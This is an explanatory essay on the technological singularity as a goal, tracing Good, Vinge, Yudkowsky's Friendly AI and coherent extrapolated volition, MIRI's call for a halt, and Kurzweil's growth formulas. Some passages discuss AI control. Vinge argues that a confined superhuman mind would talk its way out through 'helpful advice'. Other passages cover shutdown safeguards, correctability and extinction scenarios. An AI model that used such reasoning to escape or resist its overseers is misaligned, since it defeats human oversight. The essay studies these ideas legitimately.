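# The singularity as a goal: what its advocates count as success, and why others doubt it will happen

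## What "the singularity" means, and how it became a goal

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence, or technological change driven by it, transforms human affairs. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or a model stops working. Most writing on the technological singularity is about whether and when it will happen, but since about 2000 some people have wanted it and worked to bring it about. The outcome they hope for is often called a "positive singularity", but they disagree about what it would consist of.

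An early use of "singularity" to describe human history comes from a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. By Ulam's account, they discussed technology that kept accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. The idea that smarter-than-human minds would drive the change came from elsewhere.

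### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the argument that most later accounts build on, and repeated it several times. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine capable enough to design a better one. He expected an "explosion" to follow, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and wrote that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) gave more concrete steps. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. They would educate the second machine, teach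 it how it is constructed, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) gave the argument its standard form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

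A machine that is better than people at everything is, by definition, better at designing machines too. But each round of redesign may be harder than the one before, and the dispute over the intelligence explosion is largely about whether it will be.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People sometimes quote the claim without this condition, which makes it sound like a promise. The condition is odd because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be cooperative before they knew how to make it so. Despite the danger, Good wanted such a machine built early, and he opened the chapter by claiming that the survival of man depended on it.

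### Vinge's question

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its present name, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In the paper, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might happen: people could develop superhuman AI, a large computer network could "wake up" together with its users, interfaces between people and computers could become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the brain itself.

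Whatever the route, he expected progress to speed up sharply, including progress in creating even more intelligent minds. He compared this to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection works, but people can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster than we do would open a similar gap between themselves and us, and our models of the world would then no longer work.

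Vinge did not think anyone could prevent this, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also did not think people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. If your captors thought a million times more slowly than you do, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free within some years of your own time. He thought building rules into the machine's mind would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than machines without them, and human competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

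Vinge's abstract had asked whether, if people cannot avoid the singularity, "can events be guided so that we may survive?" His answer was a hesitant yes. He reasoned that humans would start the process and so had some freedom to set its initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche, though it may not be clear which push is the right one. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than AI, but by the end he claimed only that it might give people more options. One reviewer had told him that enhanced individuals would make "a rather sinister elite", and he suspected that a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than one with an evolutionary history of deadly competition.

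Vinge also tried to describe the best case, in which humans would become their own successors, those who stayed unaltered would be treated kindly, and immortality would be achievable. But he saw problems even with this outcome. A mind of fixed capacity that lived for thousands of years would end up repeating itself like a tape loop, so an immortal mind has to grow, and once it has grown enough it may feel little kinship with the person it used to be. If minds can also copy and merge parts of themselves, the ordinary idea of a self no longer holds. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes separate and unchanging minds, although he thought some notions of ethics would still apply. This is a deeper problem for advocates than getting the date wrong, because they could predict the result accurately and in full and still not know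 whether to call it a success.

### Three schools, and why they conflict

By 2007, writers were using "singularity" for several different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the ideas into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder, "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
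|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, possibly Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before it. | Only a mind as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
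| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that makes smarter minds closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits. | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

The phrase "more than one" in the last row comes from the physics of chain reactions. If each improvement led on average to 0.9 others, a single improvement would produce about ten in all, counting the first, and then the process would die out. If the average is above 1, the chain is expected to keep growing until something else stops it.

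The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. A person can hold that change is accelerating, that it will produce minds smarter than ours and that those minds will accelerate it further. But suppose a forecaster describes the year 2099 by extending the curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, he can't do this, because he would have to outguess minds smarter than his own. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is right, his curve is wrong, because machines doing research at the speed of transistors will outpace a trend set by human brains. Yudkowsky spells out only these two conflicts, but the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion claims also conflict with each other. The strong intelligence-explosion claim is that intelligence will surge towards its physical limits, which is a prediction about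 what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives, and the strong event-horizon claim rules out such predictions.

The looseness did not go away. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for instance, used "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. According to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI risk, people who work on AI alignment now make little use of the older word. They mostly use narrower terms:

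- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do.
- A **superintelligence** is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain.
- **Recursive self-improvement** is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. When it is strong enough that AI progress keeps accelerating without growing human effort, it amounts to an intelligence explosion.
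- **Takeoff** is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it fast or slow by how long it takes. Speed and smoothness are separate questions, since a takeoff without any sudden jump can still become very fast.
- **Alignment** means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. The concern is older than the present term: Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, already separated the question of how to create a greater-than-human mind from the question of whether that mind would benefit the world.

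### From believer to activist

The singularity can be a forecast, an event or a goal that people work to bring about. Vinge forecast that it would happen between 2005 and 2030. The event could happen whether or not anyone foresaw it or wanted it. If a superintelligence appeared in 2029 and killed everyone, Vinge's forecast would have been correct, but everyone who had worked for a good singularity would have failed. A person can also work for a singularity while thinking it unlikely.

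The science-fiction writer David Brin made a similar distinction in an essay quoted at length in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a book chapter by the British futurist David Wood. In Brin's "positive singularity", society becomes wiser and more knowledgeable, and ordinary people can take part in dramatic self-improvement without being forced to. In his "negative singularity", technology also advances rapidly, but in ways that people today would find loathsome. Since both involve rapid progress, that progress alone cannot count as success.

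The changing definition of "Singularitarian" shows how the forecast became a goal. Mark Plus coined the word, and an early definition covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, "and who works to that end". Yudkowsky explained that "-arian" would now mean an active advocate rather than a believer, and "Singularity" would mean the event itself rather than the idea. He also graded commitment, giving 25% for helping when an opportunity happens to arise, 50% for looking for opportunities, and 80% for planning and creating them.

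Yudkowsky recalls, in a passage reproduced on the Alignment Forum, that he asked Plus for ownership of the word "Singularitarian" and received it. He adds, "I define the term to involve activism." People outside his circle soon used the word more loosely. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* (2013) records that Kurzweil called a chapter of his 2005 book "Ich bin ein Singularitarian" and used the word to describe his own vision of technology improving the world, while other writers applied it to anyone who expects a singularity. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

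His institute, the Singularity Institute, kept to the activist sense. In a short statement of purpose, it said that it did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur, and that its job was to find out how to make the result good, not to predict whether it would be. It reasoned that trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. Vinge's position left a little room for intervention, because he held that the singularity was bound to come if it was possible at all, but that how it would come about was still partly open.

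### Aiming at what nobody can foresee

Anyone who works for a good singularity needs the outcome to be open, but also needs some idea of which present actions make a good one more likely. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, nobody can have such an idea, and well-meant efforts are as likely to do harm as good. The puzzle also arises outside Vinge's school. I. J. Good expected the intelligence explosion to "transform society in an unimaginable way", and he still wanted people to hurry towards it.

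Wood's chapter answers part of the puzzle with an analogy. If a terrorist wires a nuclear weapon to a radioactive trigger, no one can predict when it will explode, but everyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating. Similarly, people can be confident that a change will be profound while being uncertain about the details. This is a good argument for urgency, but it doesn't show how to make the change a good one.

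A better reply is that the claim of absolute unpredictability is too strong. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea, and 13 sent comments. In the open discussion that followed, Finney (1998) argued that even if people are like ants to the minds that come after the singularity, they could still predict some of those minds' behaviour, as ants can predict some human behaviour. Vinge (1998) gave ground in his reply, *Singularity*. He claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances, a much weaker claim than absolute unpredictability. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) thought that people still knew no more about the world after the singularity, though perhaps more about the run-up to it.

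It may be enough to foresee what a machine will achieve without foreseeing how. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves, but he can predict with some confidence that it will beat him, because he knows it is designed to win. Good's 1959 advice to give the machines the aim of serving human beings relies on this kind of foresight. It works only if someone can state the right aim and make the machine keep to it. Vinge's doubts about good and evil in the new era are relevant to whether anyone can state the right aim.

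Advocates define success differently depending on what they try to settle in advance. Kurzweil specifies an outcome, humans merging with their machines, which requires judging today what will be worth having afterwards. Yudkowsky came to specify a procedure, in which the AI works out what humanity would want on reflection and acts on that. Nobody then needs to know the answer beforehand, but much depends on the procedure being right the first time. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill mostly specify a starting position from which people who know more than we do could still reach a very good future. This approach is the closest of the three to Vinge's "initial conditions", and it raises the same worry he had about which push is the right one.

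## Friendly AI: success as doing what humanity would want on reflection

Before he proposed a procedure for working out what humanity would want, Yudkowsky (1999) defined the goal in *The Plan to Singularity* as the existence of at least one "transhuman", a mind smarter than any human, with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future. Failure was any event that sterilised Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, because a singularity could then never happen. Widespread war and billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure, since he thought most of his readers wanted to share the singularity with as much of humanity as possible.

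This definition doesn't cover what the transhuman would want. He planned for an AI to improve itself until it could decide what to do next, and left that decision to the AI.

### A race against nanotechnology

The plan depended on a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and overtake people through recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky set 2010 as a target rather than a forecast, and thought 2005 would be better. He believed that nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he estimated that AI had to be built by 2010 to arrive before nanotechnology did.

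He didn't think a small private team could write a mind in that time, so he planned for volunteers to develop the core of the AI as open-source software. Companies would use early versions as programming tools, starting with an intelligent debugger. The savings would create an industry, which would supply improvements the project could never afford. A new non-profit, the Singularity Institute, would begin with one or two full-time developers and eventually rent supercomputers to run the finished program. If hostile laws obstructed the project, it could move to Australia or China.

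Within a year or so, Yudkowsky had dropped much of this. After the institute opened in July 2000, he added a note that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private research team to build one with fewer resources, and that the open-source industry might be unnecessary. By 2010, nobody had built a seed AI and no nanotechnological war had occurred.

### Sharing the result, whatever it was

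*The Singularitarian Principles*, which redefined a Singularitarian as an activist, also contained rules about who should benefit. Its principle of Globalism required a Singularitarian to want the singularity for everyone. Someone who worked for a singularity in the hope of becoming the first human mind copied into a computer and leaving the rest of humanity behind would not qualify. Yudkowsky did not require altruism or optimism. Someone who believed that the singularity would exterminate humanity could still be a Singularitarian, provided that they expected to die with everyone else.

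He hoped for "Apotheosis", an endless life in which every human being would keep growing in mind, intelligence and strength of personality. He accepted that this might be unattainable. Superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up for their atoms. In that case, he wrote, perhaps the superintelligences would be right and we would be wrong.

He still wanted the singularity as soon as possible. The principle of Solidarity rests on the claim that someone will sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence is the better risk because it can at least have a conscience. He argued that delay would only postpone this choice while people kept dying, by his count 150,000 a day. He added that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay alive. He also thought that any effective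 delay would need coercion, which would drive the work into secret laboratories, probably those of rogue states or terrorists.

The argument from daily deaths is weaker than it looks. His figure comes to about 55 million deaths a year, a little under 1% of the six billion people then alive. Even if a successful singularity would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would, on average, save more of the people then alive than would die because of it. So the argument depends almost entirely on his other claim, that waiting would not improve the odds.

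His principle of Nonsuppression was the most surprising, because he expected nanotechnology to lead inevitably to a short, planetwide war, yet opposed banning or regulating its development. He thought that only outlaws would then develop it. He also noted that some people feared AI and placed their hopes in nanotechnology, and that if each camp tried to suppress the other's work, both would lose to less thoughtful organisations. He expected a law against nanotechnology to lead to laws against AI, and he did not trust anyone, himself included, to know which research was dispensable. The principle did allow people to try to stop dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, and to directly oppose any project that attacked their own.

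He took the commitment to intelligence furthest in a passage on what he called the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction. Even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, he wrote, creating one might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He called this prospect much less attractive than Apotheosis. But the passage takes for granted that whatever replaced humanity would be better, and an AI can be far more intelligent than people without wanting anything worth having. (Whether AI successors could ever be an acceptable replacement for humanity is still in dispute among advocates.)

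Yudkowsky was once sure that a superintelligent mind would also be supremely ethical. By the revised edition of April 2001, he still thought this was probably true, but said he did not know whether such ethics would look like kindness or love to us. He added that the invention of Friendly AI had complicated things.

### The turn to Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI*, which the Singularity Institute published two months later, made the AI's goals part of the definition of success. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. It had to stay friendly however advanced it became, so its makers could not rely on keeping it ignorant, deceiving it or restraining it by force. He summarised friendly behaviour as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but warned that this was a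 description for people, not something to program into a machine.

Sceptics asked how anyone could define friendliness when people disagree about morality. They often gave the example of an AI that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and converts the Solar System into computers to do it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that the example works only because everyone in the audience agrees that this would be unfriendly. If at least 95% of people agree on such a case, the programmers have a goal, even if they don't know how to achieve it.

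He also wanted the AI's morality to be independent of the people who wrote it. He described a person as having three layers: mental machinery that nearly all humans share, abilities and emotional strengths that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs. He wanted the AI to base its morality on the first two and ignore its programmers' personal beliefs. He expected that adding up everyone's shared dispositions would cancel out selfish wishes, because each favours a different person, and reinforce altruistic ones. If a later researcher found a better philosophy and wrote *Creating Friendlier AI*, an ideal Friendly AI would correct its own design to match.

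Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped for a "Transition Guide", a Friendly AI far beyond human ability that could decide how to use its power and whether to use it at all. He guessed that it would become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the whole Solar System that left people free to do anything except harm others. He reasoned that if separate AIs each ran their own society, sooner or later one would turn out to be an aggressor, or would create and torture minds behind defences that nobody could break. Under a Sysop, everyone alive might receive a six-billionth of the Solar System and the choice between uploading their mind and staying on Earth. But he insisted that programmers should not build the Sysop in, because the AI had to work out whether it was a good idea from its morality and from facts that people might not yet know.

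The book also proposes a practical safeguard. A self-improving AI should count its improvements, and if it makes 50,000 without a programmer checking them, it should stop improving itself and call for help. If the count reaches 51,000 anyway, it should save its state and shut down. He thought this safeguard would work only while the AI was immature. A more capable AI would notice it, so the AI would have to agree with the reasons for it.

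Yudkowsky's policy did not change with his goal. He rejected regulation because he thought legislators would choose rules that sounded absolute but did not work, and no court could verify that a design would produce a Friendly AI. He also rejected "relinquishment", the proposal by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, that humanity should give up the most dangerous technologies. He wrote that a world united enough to do that could more easily end hunger. He predicted that even an all-out project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careful team would not lose its lead.

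### Fred and the two boxes

By 2004, Yudkowsky thought the problem was much harder. His paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) divided Friendly AI into three problems. One was to keep an AI's goal fixed while it rewrites itself, which he considered relatively straightforward in theory. Another was to choose something good for the AI to do. The hardest was to specify any goal that doesn't end in human extinction. For instance, an AI that learns to make humans smile might cover the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. His new proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), addressed only the problem of choosing something good for the AI to do.

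Yudkowsky introduced the idea with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knew this and handed him box A would not be helping him.

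With the boxes, one missing fact separates the real Fred from the Fred who would choose correctly. If someone asks what Fred would want a superintelligence to do, the gap is far wider. Fred comes from a remote island where nobody has heard of AI, and he would need years of education and answers to moral questions that he can't yet ask. He might come out of it a different person, and which person might depend on chance. To say what he "would want", one needs a procedure that takes the present Fred as input and works out the result. Yudkowsky called this procedure a "dynamic", and he measured how far its results could be trusted in three ways:

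- **Spread** is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas is spread out.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he wouldn't want the banana once he had it but would complain if he didn't get it.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

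Yudkowsky warned people not to act on their guesses about what others would want on reflection. He thought humans guess badly and are too ready to interfere for other people's good, so if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand. He thought a superintelligence needed a different rule because literal obedience would be so dangerous. He saw little moral difference between shooting someone dead and giving them a genie that warns them about a fatal wish and then grants it.

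### The definition, clause by clause

CEV applies this idea to everyone at once. The AI would work out what humanity would wish for under a series of conditions, and act on that.

The first two conditions are that we "knew more" and "thought faster". Knowing more corrects factual mistakes, as with the boxes. Thinking faster, which also covers thinking better, corrects poor plans. If Fred has designed an elaborate contraption of ropes and sticks to reach a banana, but another week of thought would show him a simple way, his volition is to use the simple way.

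The next condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but the AI can see that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded as he wishes, he would be horrified at his earlier plan, so the AI should leave the killing out of his volition. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to capture both what is "human" (what we are) and what is "humane" (what we wish we were).

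The AI should also work out what we would want if we "had grown up farther together". People form their views among other people, so it should model humanity as a society that keeps talking and arguing rather than as billions of individuals who each reflect alone.

The remaining clauses concern how to use the results. The AI should act only where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". If our course depends on decisions we have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. It should also act only where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Strong and clear wishes count for more, so a mild and muddled preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. Finally, the AI should extrapolate and interpret our wishes as we would wish it to. It should leave out desires that Fred would not want it to count, and it should replace itself if humanity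 would prefer a different procedure or no such AI at all.

The original proposal also required little consensus to stop the AI from doing something (a "no"), but a great deal to make it steer humanity towards one particular future (a "yes"). Spread, muddle and distance should also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Yudkowsky gave the example of distant future selves who have an 80% probability of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. That would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

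Two days after writing the essay, he partly took this rule back. CEV, he decided, should be only an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what humanity wants to replace it with. If every change needed broad compromise, people might never be able to correct mistakes in the programmers' first version. So he now preferred to let a sufficiently strong agreement rewrite the whole procedure, and kept the rule about "yes" and "no" mainly as a possible feature of the world afterwards. This makes early mistakes easier to correct but removes a protection at the riskiest moment. If the AI has extrapolated badly, a mistaken "yes" could replace everything, including the means of noticing the mistake.

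### Why a procedure, and what could stop it

Yudkowsky's main reason for this indirect approach was that any list of moral principles would be incomplete. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI that served ten of them perfectly might sacrifice the rest, for example by taking away people's liberty to keep them safe. A fixed list would also preserve the mistakes of its time. If people in 1800 had fixed their values this way, they might have made slavery permanent, and we may be making equally serious mistakes without knowing it.

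Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were clever enough to build a Friendly AI and sincerely afraid of ruining the future. Telling them to adopt his values would be as useless as their telling him to follow the Qur'an. But each side could advise the other to distrust its present opinions, work out what it would think if it knew more, and include everyone in the world. He concluded that he should take the same advice. The argument works only on people who already fear that they are wrong, and Yudkowsky admitted that it would not move someone who simply wanted to own the world. He also didn't know whether even the cautious projects would find that they had nothing left to fight over.

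If humanity's volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. But a good outcome would probably look terrible. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 would be shocked by much that we count as progress, and Yudkowsky thought it certain that something about the future would horrify us in the same way. A judge would have to tell moral progress from a malfunction, and might feel the same horror at both. He left open whether the theory would require a judge.

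Eliezer Yudkowsky held that the programmers of a Friendly AI could refuse to run it or switch it off, but could not adjust it to get an answer they liked: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the first version failed, he allowed them about three tries in total. Choosing among three options carries about 1.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and he thought programmers should have no more influence than that over humanity's future.

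### Would our wishes agree?

The most basic objection to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is that it may have no answer to find, because people who knew more and thought longer might still want incompatible things. Yudkowsky replied that many disagreements come from factual errors, bad reasoning or impulses people would rather not have, all of which extrapolation would remove. He also expected hatred to cancel out, since Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things. He thought the wishes of people who love everyone would instead reinforce each other, like the light waves in a laser.

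The comparison works for mutual hatred, but not for a hatred that most of the world shares. If nearly everyone despised the same small group, and reflection did not change their minds, their wishes would reinforce one another, just as loving wishes do. Some disagreements also seem to come from neither ignorance nor hatred. Two well-informed and kind people may still differ about how much liberty to give up for safety, or how much animal suffering matters.

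Yudkowsky granted that people's extrapolated wishes might not agree enough to guide an AI. He thought programmers could then try a little harder, by extrapolating further or changing the order of the steps, but should not search through many versions until one produced agreement. If nothing worked, the project should fail and the AI should shut down. That answer is honest, and safe if the shutdown works, but it means that someone could carry out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) perfectly and get nothing from it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel later proposed alternatives that stay closer to the values people hold now.

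### Whose wishes count?

CEV starts from the humans who are alive when it runs. Yudkowsky thought that this group could decide whether to admit others, such as chimpanzees, in the next round, but that its members might refuse for selfish reasons. He also considered a similar problem within humanity, in which only 20% of people would become kind on reflection. The other 80% might vote to exclude them, or might allow anyone with enough computing power to create and torture innocent minds. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

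Christian Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's readers, found this alarming and asked whether the procedure should protect certain rights whatever the majority thought. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about such rights only from people, and that a programmer who wrote them in would be imposing his own morality on the world. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would add its own bill of rights when it replaced the first procedure.

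Rovner would have preferred an AI that followed each person's own volition and let nobody overrule anyone else. Yudkowsky objected that this can't be undone, because fully independent individuals would have no way to choose another system, whereas a collective procedure could still choose to give everyone full independence. Such an AI might also turn a six-month-old into something other than an adult human, since it would extrapolate only the infant's own wishes, and a six-month-old does not want to become an adult human. Another reader, Samantha Atkins, asked whether a few unusually wise people might have a better vision than the majority. Yudkowsky answered that someone would have to define wisdom to pick them, and that if extrapolation can make the best people wiser, it can do the same for everyone.

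These replies show that the alternatives to CEV also involve moral choices, but CEV is still not neutral. Counting every living human, and nobody else, is a moral position that some people oppose. Yudkowsky came close to saying this when he wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

### Could anyone compute it?

No one can predict what billions of people would think after decades of further growth, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to estimate a range of possible results. He thought a population might be easier to predict than a person, much as a pollster can forecast an election without knowing how any one voter will vote. For example, an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition on reflection. Such estimates could be enough for "emergency first aid" to civilisation, after which people would make their own decisions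 and eventually vote on them directly.

A detailed enough model of a person might itself be a person, with its own experiences and interests. If so, the AI would be creating and deleting people to consult them. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to use cruder models, but he worried that this might bias the results, particularly about which models count as conscious. He had no solution and told readers to ask again in a year.

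A greater difficulty is that programmers would need a generally intelligent AI before they could teach it the extrapolation, which Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to write as an ordinary program. That AI would need to understand people extremely well and care about their extrapolated wishes, rather than about something that merely resembled those wishes in training. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) describes what a trustworthy superintelligence should do, so it is useful only to people who can already build one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his essay contained none of the technical work.

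### From Friendly AI to a halt

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) still described this technical work on Friendly AI as the institute's primary approach. They argued that a mind with good goals would keep them as it rewrote itself, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill. The difficulty was finding such a mind among all the possible ones. They thought a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because AI promised such large benefits and competitive advantages, but they counted international cooperation among the things that could improve the odds of "a positive Singularity".

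The institute's researchers Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion* that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously if people could achieve it. This was a change from 1999, when a sufficiently powerful mind had counted as success in itself.

Yudkowsky later decided that CEV was too complicated a target for the first advanced AI. In an entry for the reference site Arbital, he wrote that the first one should carry out limited tasks under human direction, and that CEV might suit a later one. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he called CEV unworkable on a first try because human values are too complex to get right without practice. He thought the more modest goal of building an AI that accepts correction was also extremely difficult, because accepting correction conflicts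 with the way goal-directed systems tend to reason.

Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI, has also reversed its policy. In 2024 it announced that its priority was to persuade governments to agree on an international halt to developing smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same demand in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. MIRI has said that it still wants humanity to build such systems once it knows how to do so safely, and that never building them would be a tragedy.

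The halt faces the objections that Yudkowsky raised against relinquishment in 2001. It needs more unity than the world's governments usually show, and it becomes harder to enforce as computing power gets cheaper. He now supports it because he no longer expects a careful team to solve the problem first. If he is right, the daily deaths he once cited against delay are still a real loss, but building AI faster would not prevent them.

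## Kurzweil: success as humans merging with their machines

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who now works at Google, is the best-known member of the accelerating-change school. He expects people to become superior minds themselves, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to build a mind superior to ours that would act on our behalf. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean the event in which people will connect their brains to computers, merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them.

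Kurzweil's earlier definition, in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), was looser: a future period of change so fast and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* criticized this as vaguer than the older idea of machine superintelligence. The 2024 definition is more exact, but it includes humans merging with machines, which makes that part of the success true by definition. If a superintelligent AI appeared in 2045 and nobody had merged with it, Vinge would say that the singularity had happened, but the event would not meet Kurzweil's 2024 definition.

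### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his 2001 essay of that name, he argued that any evolutionary process speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. For instance, engineers use today's computers to design better ones. As a technology gets cheaper and more useful, people also spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises. He thinks biological evolution works the same way and that technology continues it.

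One of Kurzweil's favourite examples of exponential growth is the Human Genome Project. By his account, as Fortune reported it, scientists had finished only 1% of the work seven years into the fifteen-year project, and critics thought they would fail. But if the finished share doubles every year, 1% grows to more than 100% in seven years.

Kurzweil gives the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the 2005 book. He writes V for computing power per unit of cost and W for knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

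V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V = c₁c₂W

W grows in proportion to its own size, so it grows exponentially, and so does V. Kurzweil adds that spending on computers is also growing exponentially, which speeds up the growth of W. This makes the exponent itself grow exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. His evidence is that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

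The model assumes that c₂ stays constant, so that the same amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If discoveries get harder as people use up the easy ones, c₂ falls and growth slows. (The dispute over diminishing returns in AI research is about the same possibility.)

### From computing per dollar to 2045

Kurzweil fitted a formula to the computers of the twentieth century:

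calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, 3.4 to the power of 1.23 is about 4.505. Multiplying by six and subtracting 11 gives an exponent of 16.03, so $1,000 should buy about 10^16 calculations per second. Kurzweil estimates that reproducing the functions of a human brain takes the same number, so he expected a computer with the brain's capacity to cost $1,000 by about 2023. He estimates that simulating every neuron and connection would take a thousand times more. But if the computing power $1,000 buys doubles every year, even a thousandfold error moves the date by only ten years.

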